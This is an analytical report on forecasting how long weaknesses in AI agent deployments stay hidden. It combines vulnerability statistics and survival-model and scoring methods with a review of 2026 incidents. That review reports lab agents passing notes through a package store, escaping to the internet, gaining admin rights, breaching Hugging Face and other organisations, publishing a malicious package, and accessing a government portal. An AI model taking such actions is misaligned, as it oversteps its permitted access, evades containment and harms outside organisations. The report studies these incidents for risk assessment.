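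The case shows why the lag should be measured separately for a flaw in a product and for an unpatched server. For the product, the lag had ended by April 2025, when the fix came out. Each server still running the old version remained exposed until its owner updated it, much as leaked keys kept working for years after GitGuardian had warned their owners. Clark expects agents to make unpatched servers more dangerous, because an agent can try every old vulnerability at almost no cost. The attacker was soon active again. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a second campaign on 20 July.

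### From OpenAI's package store to Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents being tested at AI laboratories entered the systems of outside organisations. Laboratories keep transcripts of what their agents do, so several of these cases have unusually exact dates.

The best-documented failure began inside OpenAI, which was training and testing agents in isolated environments. It had not enabled internet access in many of them. The agents shared an internal package store, from which they could fetch software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in the store on 12 May, asking others for a missing file. Other agents found and answered such notes. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet.

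OpenAI's staff saw signs of this several times before they understood it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use the notes and get internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. Security staff rebuilt it after discovering that agents had gained administrator rights. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July.

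A day later, agents regained internet access by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face was the first to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was.

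On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure led its investigators to the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation also say that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

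The time to discovery depends on what counts as discovery. The times in the table start from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the store.

| Date | Who knew what | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees the notes and the internet access | About 0 |
| 27 June | Security responders link the activity to a test | 32 |
| 5 July | Security staff find that agents have administrator rights | 40 |
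| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by unknown agents | 51 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 56 |

A failure is visible only once somebody outside the team running the system knows about it. If the team that noticed in May was also running the training, the failure became visible on 27 June, after 32 days. If a different team was running the training, the lag was close to zero. The start date is also debatable, because OpenAI had closed the first routes by 6 July and the agents then found another. If the second route counts as a new weakness, the lag runs from 8 July and lasts 12 days, until OpenAI made the connection.

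By any of these counts, the monitoring produced evidence well before the break-in at Hugging Face. The longest delay was between noticing a symptom and understanding it, as when the US Justice Department saw suspicious traffic from Orion but nobody traced it to the planted code.

### A review at Anthropic, an alarm in Britain

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

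The earliest incidents happened in April, so they went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner company that ran the test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that more thorough reviews of the transcripts or network logs could have revealed the problem. The evidence had been available all along, and people found it about a day after they started looking.

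Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. In one incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI. PyPI's automated defences removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, but the model's part in the attack apparently stayed unknown until the July review.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of detection. The institute's investigation found sustained activity beyond the scope of the test, but the article gives no start date for that activity. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately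 given the model internet access, and it reported the incident on 4 August.

### The Australian government portal

TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the Australian case to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for the company's internal work when it gained unauthorised access to a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent reached both public and non-public files and that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to The News International's *Australia says OpenAI AI agent hacked government system, but informed months later* (2026).

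*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and conceded that it should have notified the government sooner after discovering the breaches.

The apology shows that OpenAI noticed first, but the public accounts do not give the date. For most of the delay of almost three months, nobody may have known, or OpenAI may have known while the government did not. Breach notices from American companies have the same problem. Some time may also have passed after the government found out, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

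This laboratory case is the closest to ordinary office use, because the agent had a research task and no instruction to break into anything. It may not be a one-off, since Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reports that Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems, found OpenAI's agents probing data providers for security flaws during routine tasks.

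### Ten cases and their dates

The table lists each case with the four dates that matter for the lag. "First triggered" means the first known time an attacker or the agent itself used the weakness.

| Case | Weakness introduced | First triggered | Noticed | Made public | Who noticed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Unknown | No documented attack | Unknown | June 2025 | Researchers |
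| Replit's deleted database | Unknown | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 | The user |
| JADEPUFFER, Langflow server | Unknown; fix available April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 1 July 2026 | Sysdig |
| JADEPUFFER, victim's database | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1 July 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's package store | Unknown; in place by 20 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May 2026 | By 26 August 2026 | An OpenAI team |
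| Hugging Face | Unknown | 11 July 2026 | Week of 13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests | Unknown | April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | Unknown | 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | The institute |
| Services Australia portal | Unknown | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | 23–24 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gym-booking assistant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 10 August 2026 | Unknown |

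None of the ten cases has a known introduction date, so a forecaster can only set limits on the lag. Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests in February 2025, so the faulty set-up could have affected them for at most about 17 months before the review, and it lasted at least from April to July. Exact start dates exist mainly for planted packages, such as the hijacked releases of LiteLLM, because a registry records the time of each upload. Those cases are of little use for estimating the lag for a credential that someone set up carelessly.

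The time from first trigger to notice is better documented. It ranged from a few days at Hugging Face to more than 12 weeks at Anthropic. This interval corresponds to dwell time, not the full lag. There are too few cases to calculate a meaningful median.

Laboratory tests are also a poor model for the shop's support agent. Most of the tested agents were told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards, so they probably triggered weaknesses much sooner than a customer-service agent would. But the laboratories had transcripts and specialists to read them. A small firm whose agent accidentally accessed someone else's database in April might never find out, especially if the victim didn't notice either.

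Seven of the ten cases became public between 1 July and 26 August 2026. A chart of failures by month of publication would show a surge that summer, although some of the conduct dates from April and May. The cases are not independent. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, just as Toyota's first discovery led to a search that turned up more. The sample is also right-truncated, so it omits any weakness from 2025 or 2026 that will take years to surface.

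### Mandiant's view of 2025

Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. This fits the table, where the only two cases from 2025 are a demonstration with no documented harm and an accident that involved no intruder.

Mandiant's evidence comes from intrusions, however, so it would not normally include an agent that deletes its owner's database. Attackers also used AI in ways that did not cause a breach. Mandiant found that QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program, checked infected machines for AI command-line tools and used them to search for configuration files.

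How investigators classify causes matters even more. If an attacker had used the agent's over-broad credential to steal the shop's customer records in 2025, an investigator could reasonably have blamed poor access control, a systemic failure. Mandiant's finding is good evidence that AI had not yet displaced the ordinary causes of breaches, but it cannot show how many of those mistakes people made while setting up agents.

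## Deciding whether agents will follow the older pattern

Any lag measured on older technology depends on how people found weaknesses at the time. Toyota's server stayed open for nine years because nobody checked it and criminals had little use for the data. Hijacked versions of popular packages lasted only hours because thousands of people installed them at once. Before applying either figure to agents, a forecaster has to ask whether the same conditions hold for them, and how strongly.

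### Adjusting the discovery rate cause by cause

If several causes can each bring a weakness to light independently, their rates add up to the discovery rate. The forecaster can therefore split the old rate by cause, multiply each part by a factor for how much stronger or weaker that cause is for agents, and add any cause that is new:

*k*(agents) = *m*₁*k*₁ + *m*₂*k*₂ + … + *n*

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the old rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the factors, and *n* is the rate for new causes. The table gives a worked example for an over-broad permission, using invented figures.

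| Cause of discovery | Old rate per year | Factor | Rate for agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner's staff check the settings | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Outside researchers come across it | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Someone detects an attack that used it | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
| The agent does noticeable damage by itself | None | New | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.30 | | 0.295 |

The mean lag rises by only one month, from three years and four months to three years and five months. But attacks now account for half of the discoveries instead of a sixth, which matters a great deal to an insurer. The result depends heavily on the factors, which are judgements. If attacks became ten times as frequent rather than three times, the mean lag would fall to about 19 months.

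### Old flaws and new search tools

AI has made it much cheaper to search code for flaws. In August 2025, the finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026). Eight months later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had found thousands of apparently serious flaws. One search of the OpenBSD operating system, which took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

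Other searches in 2026 found very old flaws. The security firm Calif reported one that had been in Squid, a program that relays web traffic, since 1997. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes another in the programming language PHP.

These ages more likely reflect new tools working through a backlog than discovery getting slower. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that severe flaws at least ten years old were discovered several times more often than before.

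Attackers can use the same tools. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could also find and confirm flaws without human help.

For agents, this applies mainly to public code, such as MCP servers and the frameworks people build agents with. The shop's over-broad credential is not in any public code, so outsiders cannot find it by searching there. The shop could have a model check the shop's settings, but someone there has to think of it.

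### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. About 70% of websites use PHP. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4.0 (released in March 2012) through 8.5.11 as affected.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The flaw depends on a request running out of memory at a specific moment. The security team suspected that an attack was possible but found no way to carry one out. Every repair it considered had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and work stalled repeatedly, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

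Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. On 24 August, the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it.

The case contains three very different intervals. Outsiders learned of the flaw more than 14 years after the first affected version. The team had known for about two of those years that something was wrong, much as the shop had a ticket about its credential from day 40. The fix came 71 days after Calif's report.

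Three reports in two weeks, after 14 years, suggest that a new search method can lead many people to the same flaw at once. But the discoveries were not independent. OpenAI funded Calif's audit, and according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), both Calif and Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif's *php2shell* traces that history back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier flaw in how PHP handles its memory limit. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the working attack came from the August audit.

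Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, three days before its details leaked on 20 October. Somebody had either heard of the flaw early or found it independently. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, but Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries.

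### From disclosure to attack

Mandiant's estimate that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before the patch is a reason to expect shorter lags. But an average cannot establish Kutscher's conclusion that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, even though owners had ten days to update in nine of the ten cases. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

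Honeypots provide more direct evidence for AI software. *Proof Over Prediction* describes a network of decoy AI systems set up by Zenity, which sells security products for agents. A serious flaw in LiteLLM became public on 10 April 2026, and attackers were trying to exploit it on the decoys within five days. Over six weeks, eight internet addresses sent almost 600 attack requests.

A second campaign made nearly 3,000 attempts to exploit a LiteLLM weakness that was supposedly fixed in 2024. Attackers could bypass that fix, and several later releases were still vulnerable. Measuring only up to the date of the first fix would have underestimated the lag.

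The honeypots show how soon attackers try a known flaw, not how long it stayed hidden before disclosure.

### Ordinary use and rare inputs

Weaknesses can also show up during an agent's everyday work, as in the many harmful failures that involved no attacker. This shortens the lag more for agents that handle more tasks. If a weakness causes harm in one task out of 100,000, the first harm will take ten days on average for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day, and nearly three years for one that handles 100. A pilot project with a few users can therefore run for months without incident and still contain a weakness that would show up within days in a large deployment.

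Some flaws have triggers so rare that ordinary use will almost never produce them. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, that is triggered only when a single frame is divided into more than 65,000 pieces. Normal videos use a handful, so years of use by nearly every major video service did not expose it. An attacker can create such a file on purpose. For agents, a rare trigger might be an unusual request that arrives just after a particular tool has failed.

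### When nobody recognises or owns the failure

When an agent does something harmful, people may not recognise it as a failure, because the agent is using access that somebody gave it. The closest older comparison is the group of North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's data, who also used legitimate access and had a median dwell time of 122 days. Those workers were hiding, which most malfunctioning agents are not, so the comparison may overstate the delay for accidents. It fits better when an attacker has taken over a trusted agent.

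Unclear ownership also slows discovery. *Defaulting on tech debt* (Graslie, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It found that 82% of their organisations had discovered agents they did not know were running in the previous year, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent without an owner gets no routine checks, and a researcher who notices a problem may have nobody to tell. Organisations do find some of these agents eventually, but the 82% figure doesn't show how long that takes.

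Silent fixes by vendors are harder to measure. A company that hosts agents can tighten a permission or change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. The weakness disappears for customers who use those servers and never enters the record, like the Linux bugs that never received a CVE number. Customers who run their own copy may not realise they need to update, so they can stay exposed for longer than they would have with a public notice.

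### Logs that expire before the discovery

When an intrusion goes undetected for longer than the logs are kept, as the average BRICKSTORM case did, investigators may never learn which weakness let the intruder in. The table estimates how often the start of an intrusion is missing from the logs, assuming that intrusions are discovered at a constant rate.

| Dwell time | Start missing from 90-day logs | Start missing from 180-day logs |
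| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of 14 days (all intrusions) | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Median of 122 days (espionage) | 60% | 36% |
| Mean of 393 days (BRICKSTORM) | 80% | 63% |

The estimate in the first row is too optimistic because the full set of intrusions includes the slow ones in the rows below. Doubling the retention period helps, but the logs would still miss the start of most BRICKSTORM intrusions.

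The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for the same reason if an attacker spends eight months adding misleading notes to an agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that the Act does not say which details of tool calls, memory changes or delegated tasks a log must contain. A company could therefore keep its logs for years and still be unable to reconstruct what happened.

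Short logs delay discovery and also make the lag look shorter than it is. A visible failure is counted only if someone can trace it to a weakness, and long-running cases are the ones most often left out because nobody can trace them.

BRICKSTORM is extreme in that it ran on network devices that store little data and cannot run ordinary security software. But an agent's operator can choose to record every action, and the AI laboratories used their transcripts to reconstruct incidents from months earlier.

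### Replaced models and tools

A company may replace an agent's model several times a year. A replacement can remove a weakness without anyone learning that it existed, so it doesn't count as a cause of discovery.

Replacement affects the record in the same way as retiring agents does. If weaknesses surface at the worked example's rate of 0.295 a year and replacement removes them at a rate of one a year, only 23% ever surface, and those do so after nine months on average. An observer might attribute the short lags to better detection, when replacement had removed the weaknesses that would have taken longer to surface.

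Replacement can also create a weakness. The underlying mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Similarly, an old model might never have used a permission that its more capable successor uses from the first day.

A forecaster therefore has to decide which weaknesses each replacement affects. A new model may no longer follow instructions hidden in emails, in which case observation of that weakness ends on the day of the change. The over-broad credential remains, and its lag still runs from the day the engineer issued it. If a weakness exists only in combination with the new model, its lag starts when that model goes into service. To make these distinctions, the forecaster needs a record of which version was running when.

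### The case for long lags

FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and researchers have written papers about how to test software like it. Every fuzzer and human reviewer still missed its flaw for 16 years. Very few people will look closely at one shop's support agent, so the agent's weaknesses might last even longer.

But the flaws left in FFmpeg are difficult ones because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, people had already found almost all the trivial bugs in such heavily audited code. An over-broad credential is a trivial flaw that anyone can see by opening the right page, so its lag depends on whether anybody does. We can learn little about that lag from the age of a subtle error in a video decoder. Toyota better supports the argument for long lags, because the mistake there was simple and nobody looked.

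### The case for short lags

In 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over WordPress sites, and published the finding on 17 July. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that the attack worked on every version released since December 2025, so the flaw surfaced about seven months after it first shipped. The search cost about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. At that price, a developer could check every release before publishing it.

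One discovery after seven months is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 13% of flaws would surface that quickly even with the old mean lifetime of 1,501 days. The number of discoveries is stronger evidence. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in the first week of the security firm's programme with OpenAI.

People usually reply that finding a flaw does not remove it. That week of work produced 64 proposed code changes. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026), OpenAI says its models now find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of their findings. Bad reports also take up time. Since July, the PHP security team has dealt with more than 100 that were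 invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

Repairs may take years, but that affects the length of exposure rather than the lag before a failure becomes visible. The case for shorter lags is therefore strong for public code, but much weaker for private deployments, where outsiders have no code to search.

### The case that the analogy fails

A flaw in older software is in a particular piece of code, and fixing that code protects everyone who updates. An agent chooses its tools and data as it works, so it may fail under conditions that have never existed before. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an open question whether we can learn anything about one agent's vulnerabilities from another's. The laboratory incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that agents may not follow the older pattern. OpenAI's agents left each other notes and found a new way onto the internet after staff had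 closed the first, and nothing in the record of storage buckets or neglected APIs resembles this.

However, Graslie's review of eight publicly documented operations in which attackers used AI found that AI contributed nothing new to how the attackers got in. The known routes were conventional, such as stolen credentials or a published vulnerability. Graslie works for Sysdig, which investigated two of the eight cases and sells protection against such attacks. The review supports using the older record for the servers, credentials and code around an agent. It cannot support using that record for the agent's own behaviour, because it covers attackers who used AI, and most of their victims' weaknesses had nothing to do with agents.

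### A different answer for each kind of weakness

The older record is a better guide to some parts of an agent deployment than to others.

| Weakness | Older record to start from | Likely change for agents | Quality of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental flaw in public agent software | Large open-source projects: mean of about four years | Shorter for new code; old code may still produce very long lags | Good |
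| Malicious tool or package | Hours for popular hijacked packages, months for obscure ones | Longer if the harm is in plain-language instructions that scanners miss | Good for code, fair for instructions |
| Over-broad credential in a private deployment | Cloud and API cases: weeks to more than nine years | Direction uncertain; more cases end in harm | Fair |
| Harmful behaviour, or an unforeseen combination of tools | No close match; Facebook's three combined bugs took 14 months | Short for busy agents, long for rare triggers | Poor |

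For failures in an agent's behaviour, a forecaster would do better to start from the number of tasks the agent performs and how often similar agents fail in tests. That gives only the time to the first harmful action, so the forecaster would still need to add the time until somebody recognises it as a failure.

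## Building and scoring a forecast

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies whose support agents each hold an over-broad credential like the shop's, and wants to know how many of those credentials will lead to a visible failure next year. The insurer first has to decide exactly what it is forecasting. The older record then supplies a starting rate, and the differences between agents and older software suggest how to adjust that rate.

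### A question that somebody can settle

"Will agents cause serious breaches soon?" is a useless forecasting question because two people could look at the same events and answer it differently. A better question is "Of the 100 agents on this list, how many will have a visible failure traced to the listed credential between 1 January and 31 December 2027?" The forecaster should also name someone to judge disputed cases, and should decide how to count an agent if its owner retires it in June. The simplest rule is to count that agent only until June.

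Public questions need extra care with dates. In January 2028, nobody could settle a question about breaches that happened in 2027, because many companies would not have reported theirs yet. A question about breaches reported in 2027 could be settled by then, but its answer would partly reflect how quickly companies report.

A longer window can make the forecast easier. Leverett and colleagues predicted how many software flaws the US government's public database would add, and their year-ahead forecasts came within 3% on average. They found next year's total easier to predict than next month's because flaws are published unevenly. The database added 243 flaws on one day in autumn 2020 and none on some other days.

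### From a reference class to a discovery rate

If the discovery rate *k* is constant, any of three published figures will give it:

- *k* = 1 / mean lag
- *k* = ln 2 / median lag
- *k* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*, where *p* is the share that has surfaced by time *t*

The mean of 1,501 days for flaws in large software projects gives a rate of 0.243 a year. GitHub's "typical" 218 weeks gives a rate of 0.24 a year if it is a mean but only 0.17 if it is a median, so the forecaster has to find out which it is.

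A quick way to check whether the rate is constant is to apply two of the formulas to the same data. The malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* had a median lag of 67 days, which implies a rate of 3.8 a year, and a mean of 209 days, which implies 1.7. The rates differ because many packages surfaced quickly while a few lasted for years. The median-based rate better describes the first few months, but it would underestimate how many packages lasted for years.

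A forecaster may be unable to choose between two reference classes. Suppose the credential might behave like a software flaw, at 0.243 a year, or like a conspicuous setting that surfaces at 2 a year, and both seem equally likely. It's tempting to average the rates, but the forecaster should average the probabilities instead:

S(*t*) = ½e^(−0.243*t*) + ½e^(−2*t*)

This leaves about 15% of such credentials hidden after five years. The averaged rate of 1.12 a year would leave only 0.4%. Averaging the rates nearly eliminates long lags from the forecast, and these are often what the forecaster most needs to know about.

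### Three routes to visibility

A weakness can become visible because a defender finds it, because someone detects an attack that used it, or because the agent does noticeable damage in ordinary use. If the routes are independent, the chance that a weakness is still hidden is the product of the chances that each route has missed it:

S(*t*) = e^(−*k*₁*t*) × e^(−*k*₂*t*) × e^(−*k*₃*t*) = e^(−(*k*₁+*k*₂+*k*₃)*t*)

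That is why the rates add. Suppose defenders find such credentials at a rate of 0.12 a year, detected attacks reveal them at 0.08, and ordinary use reveals them at 0.043. The total rate is 0.243 a year. Each route's share of the discoveries equals its share of that total, so detected attacks account for about a third.

Over ten years, the three routes would reveal 70%, 55% and 35% of the weaknesses if each acted alone, and 91% if they acted together. The combined figure is lower than the sum of 160% because two or three routes would eventually have revealed many of the same weaknesses.

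On the attack route, someone has to use the weakness and someone else has to notice. If attackers use such credentials at a rate of 0.16 a year and defenders trace half of the attacks, the rate for this route is 0.08 a year. Dwell time adds to the lag. A dwell time of two weeks hardly matters when the lag is about four years, but it matters a great deal for a malicious package that usually surfaces within hours.

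Independence is a strong assumption. Obvious weaknesses are easier for both attackers and defenders to find, so defenders are more likely to miss a weakness that attackers have missed for three years. One route can also trigger another, as when an attack on one company prompts others to check their settings.

### One hundred agents and the first failure

Suppose that the 100 agents went into service on the same day, each with one weakness, and that each weakness surfaces independently at a rate of 0.243 a year. About 22% of the weaknesses surface within one year and 39% within two. The median lag is 2.8 years.

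With 100 weaknesses still hidden, the combined failure rate is 24.3 a year, so the first failure should surface after about 15 days on average. The last would take about 21 years.

The date of that first failure is almost no guide to the typical lag unless the reader knows how many agents were at risk. The average wait for the first failure is 15 days with 1,000 weaknesses that have a mean lag of 41 years, and also with ten that have a mean lag of five months. An early first failure is therefore weak evidence that such weaknesses usually surface within weeks.

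Even when the total number of weaknesses is known, the first failure gives little information about the mean lag. If the first of 100 weaknesses surfaces on day 15, the 95% interval for the mean lag is 1.1 to 162 years. Once 22 have surfaced, at about the end of the first year, the interval narrows to roughly 2.8 to 6.6 years.

If discovery becomes three times as fast, the median falls from 2.8 years to 0.95 years, and the first failure comes after five days on average instead of 15. An outsider watching for the first failure could easily miss this change, because chance alone often moves that date by more than ten days. The change would be clear by the end of the year, when about 52 weaknesses would have surfaced instead of 22.

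### When agents share a component

The 100 agents may all use the same MCP server, and if the weakness is in that server, a single discovery exposes all of them. In the table, every weakness still has a 22% chance of surfacing within the year, and only the amount of sharing changes. In the middle row, half of the discovery rate comes from events at a single company and half from events that expose everyone.

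| Arrangement | Average wait for the first failure | Surfaced after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 15 days | Usually between 15 and 28 |
| Half shared | 30 days | 89% chance of about 11; 11% chance of all 100 |
| Fully shared | 4.1 years | 78% chance of none; 22% chance of all 100 |

The expected number is 22 in every row, but an insurer that set its premiums by that number alone would be fine in the first row and could go bankrupt in the last.

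Sharing can also speed up discovery, because more people have a chance to notice the flaw. If each of the 100 companies exposed the shared server's flaw at a rate of 0.243 times a year and told the others, all 100 weaknesses would surface together after an average of 15 days. Hijacked versions of popular packages come close to this, so their first failure is a good guide to the typical lag.

### How wide the range should be

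The range of 15 to 28 in the independent case allows only for chance and assumes that the rate is known, but nobody knows the rate for agents. If the true rate could be anywhere from a third of 0.243 to three times 0.243, the expected number of failures in the first year could be anywhere from 8 to 52.

Leverett and colleagues distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average, while a prediction interval also covers the scatter of individual results around it, so the prediction interval is always wider. An insurer that will pay for next year's actual failures needs the prediction interval.

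The table applies the whole procedure to three weaknesses. All the rates are illustrative judgements.

| Weakness | Central rate per year | Median lag | Surfaced within a year | Range for that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open endpoint | 1.0 | 8 months | 63% | 26% to 98% |
| Over-broad permission | 0.3 | 2.3 years | 26% | 10% to 55% |
| Planted component in an obscure tool | 3.5 | 10 weeks | 97% | 63% to nearly 100% |

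The open endpoint is an address through which strangers can give the agent orders without logging in. Its estimate starts from a mean lag of three years, or a rate of about 0.33 a year, which is roughly how long Optus took to find the error on its main site. Automated scanning might triple that rate to 1.0 a year. The range runs from 0.3 a year, if scanning doesn't help, to 4 a year, if strangers find the endpoint as easily as they found Microsoft's open database.

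The over-broad permission is private, so scanning hardly helps. Its rate is close to the 0.295 a year in the earlier invented example, but the range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.8, because nobody knows how often attackers will try such permissions.

The forecast for the planted component starts from the mean lag of 209 days for older malicious packages, a rate of about 1.7 a year. It doubles that rate to allow for the scanners that registries and security firms now run. The range is wide, from 1 to 12 a year, because scanners may miss instructions written in plain language. If many companies install the same tool, they will probably learn of the problem on the same day.

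### When to revise

A forecaster should set dates for revision in advance, such as the end of each quarter. Otherwise revisions tend to follow headlines, which come in clusters. Some events justify an extra revision, for example a new attack technique that works on many agents or a change in the default permissions of a popular product.

A simple formula can show how far new evidence should move the estimate. The forecaster treats the starting rate as if it came from *a* earlier failures in *b* years of operation, added up over all agents. After *r* new failures in *T* further years of operation, the revised rate is

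*k* = (*a* + *r*) / (*b* + *T*)

The choice of *a* depends on how well the forecaster judges that the older record fits. A forecaster with modest confidence in that record might treat 0.243 a year as the result of 4 failures in 16.4 years. If one of the 100 agents then fails on the first day, the estimated mean lag falls only from 4.1 years to 3.3. If ten fail in the first quarter, when six would have been expected, the rate rises to about 0.35 and the mean lag falls to 2.9 years.

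The formula assumes that failures are independent. Ten failures caused by one flaw in a shared server are closer to a single observation, so counting them as ten would move the estimate much too far.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a weakness a 22% chance of surfacing within a year scores 0.61 if it surfaces in that time and 0.05 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

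Exaggerating does not pay. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so higher is better. It also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but it penalizes false certainty more heavily. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would score minus infinity. The log score therefore suits rare and damaging failures better.

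Scoring a set of forecasts before the deadline favors people who gave high probabilities. If the questions ask whether various weaknesses will surface by the end of 2028, some can resolve "yes" early, but none can resolve "no" until the deadline. Someone who answered 90% to every question would therefore score very well in 2027, when every resolved question would be a "yes". The fair approach is to wait for the deadline, or to ask separate questions for one, two and three years and score each group when its date arrives.

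A forecaster who has stated a whole survival curve does not have to wait. The log score can credit each weakness that has surfaced with the curve's density at its lag, and each one still hidden with the probability that it would last this long. With a constant rate *k*, the total is

*r* ln *k* − *kT*

where *r* is the number surfaced and *T* is the total time that all the weaknesses, surfaced or not, have spent hidden.

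Suppose 22 of the 100 weaknesses have surfaced after a year. Those 22 were hidden for a combined total of about 11 years and the other 78 for a total of 78 years, so *T* is about 89. A forecaster who predicted a rate of 0.243 a year scores −53, and one who predicted 0.729 scores −72. If the judge leaves out the 78 that haven't surfaced, the scores become −34 and −15, so the worse forecast gets the higher score.

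Waiting for results from agents could take years, so a forecaster can also test the method on older data. Leverett and colleagues insist on separating that data strictly by date, so that the forecast uses nothing from the test period. They fault an earlier study for adding up 12 monthly forecasts and comparing the total with the year's result, because the later forecasts had used data from earlier in that year.

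### Gartner's forecasts for 2028

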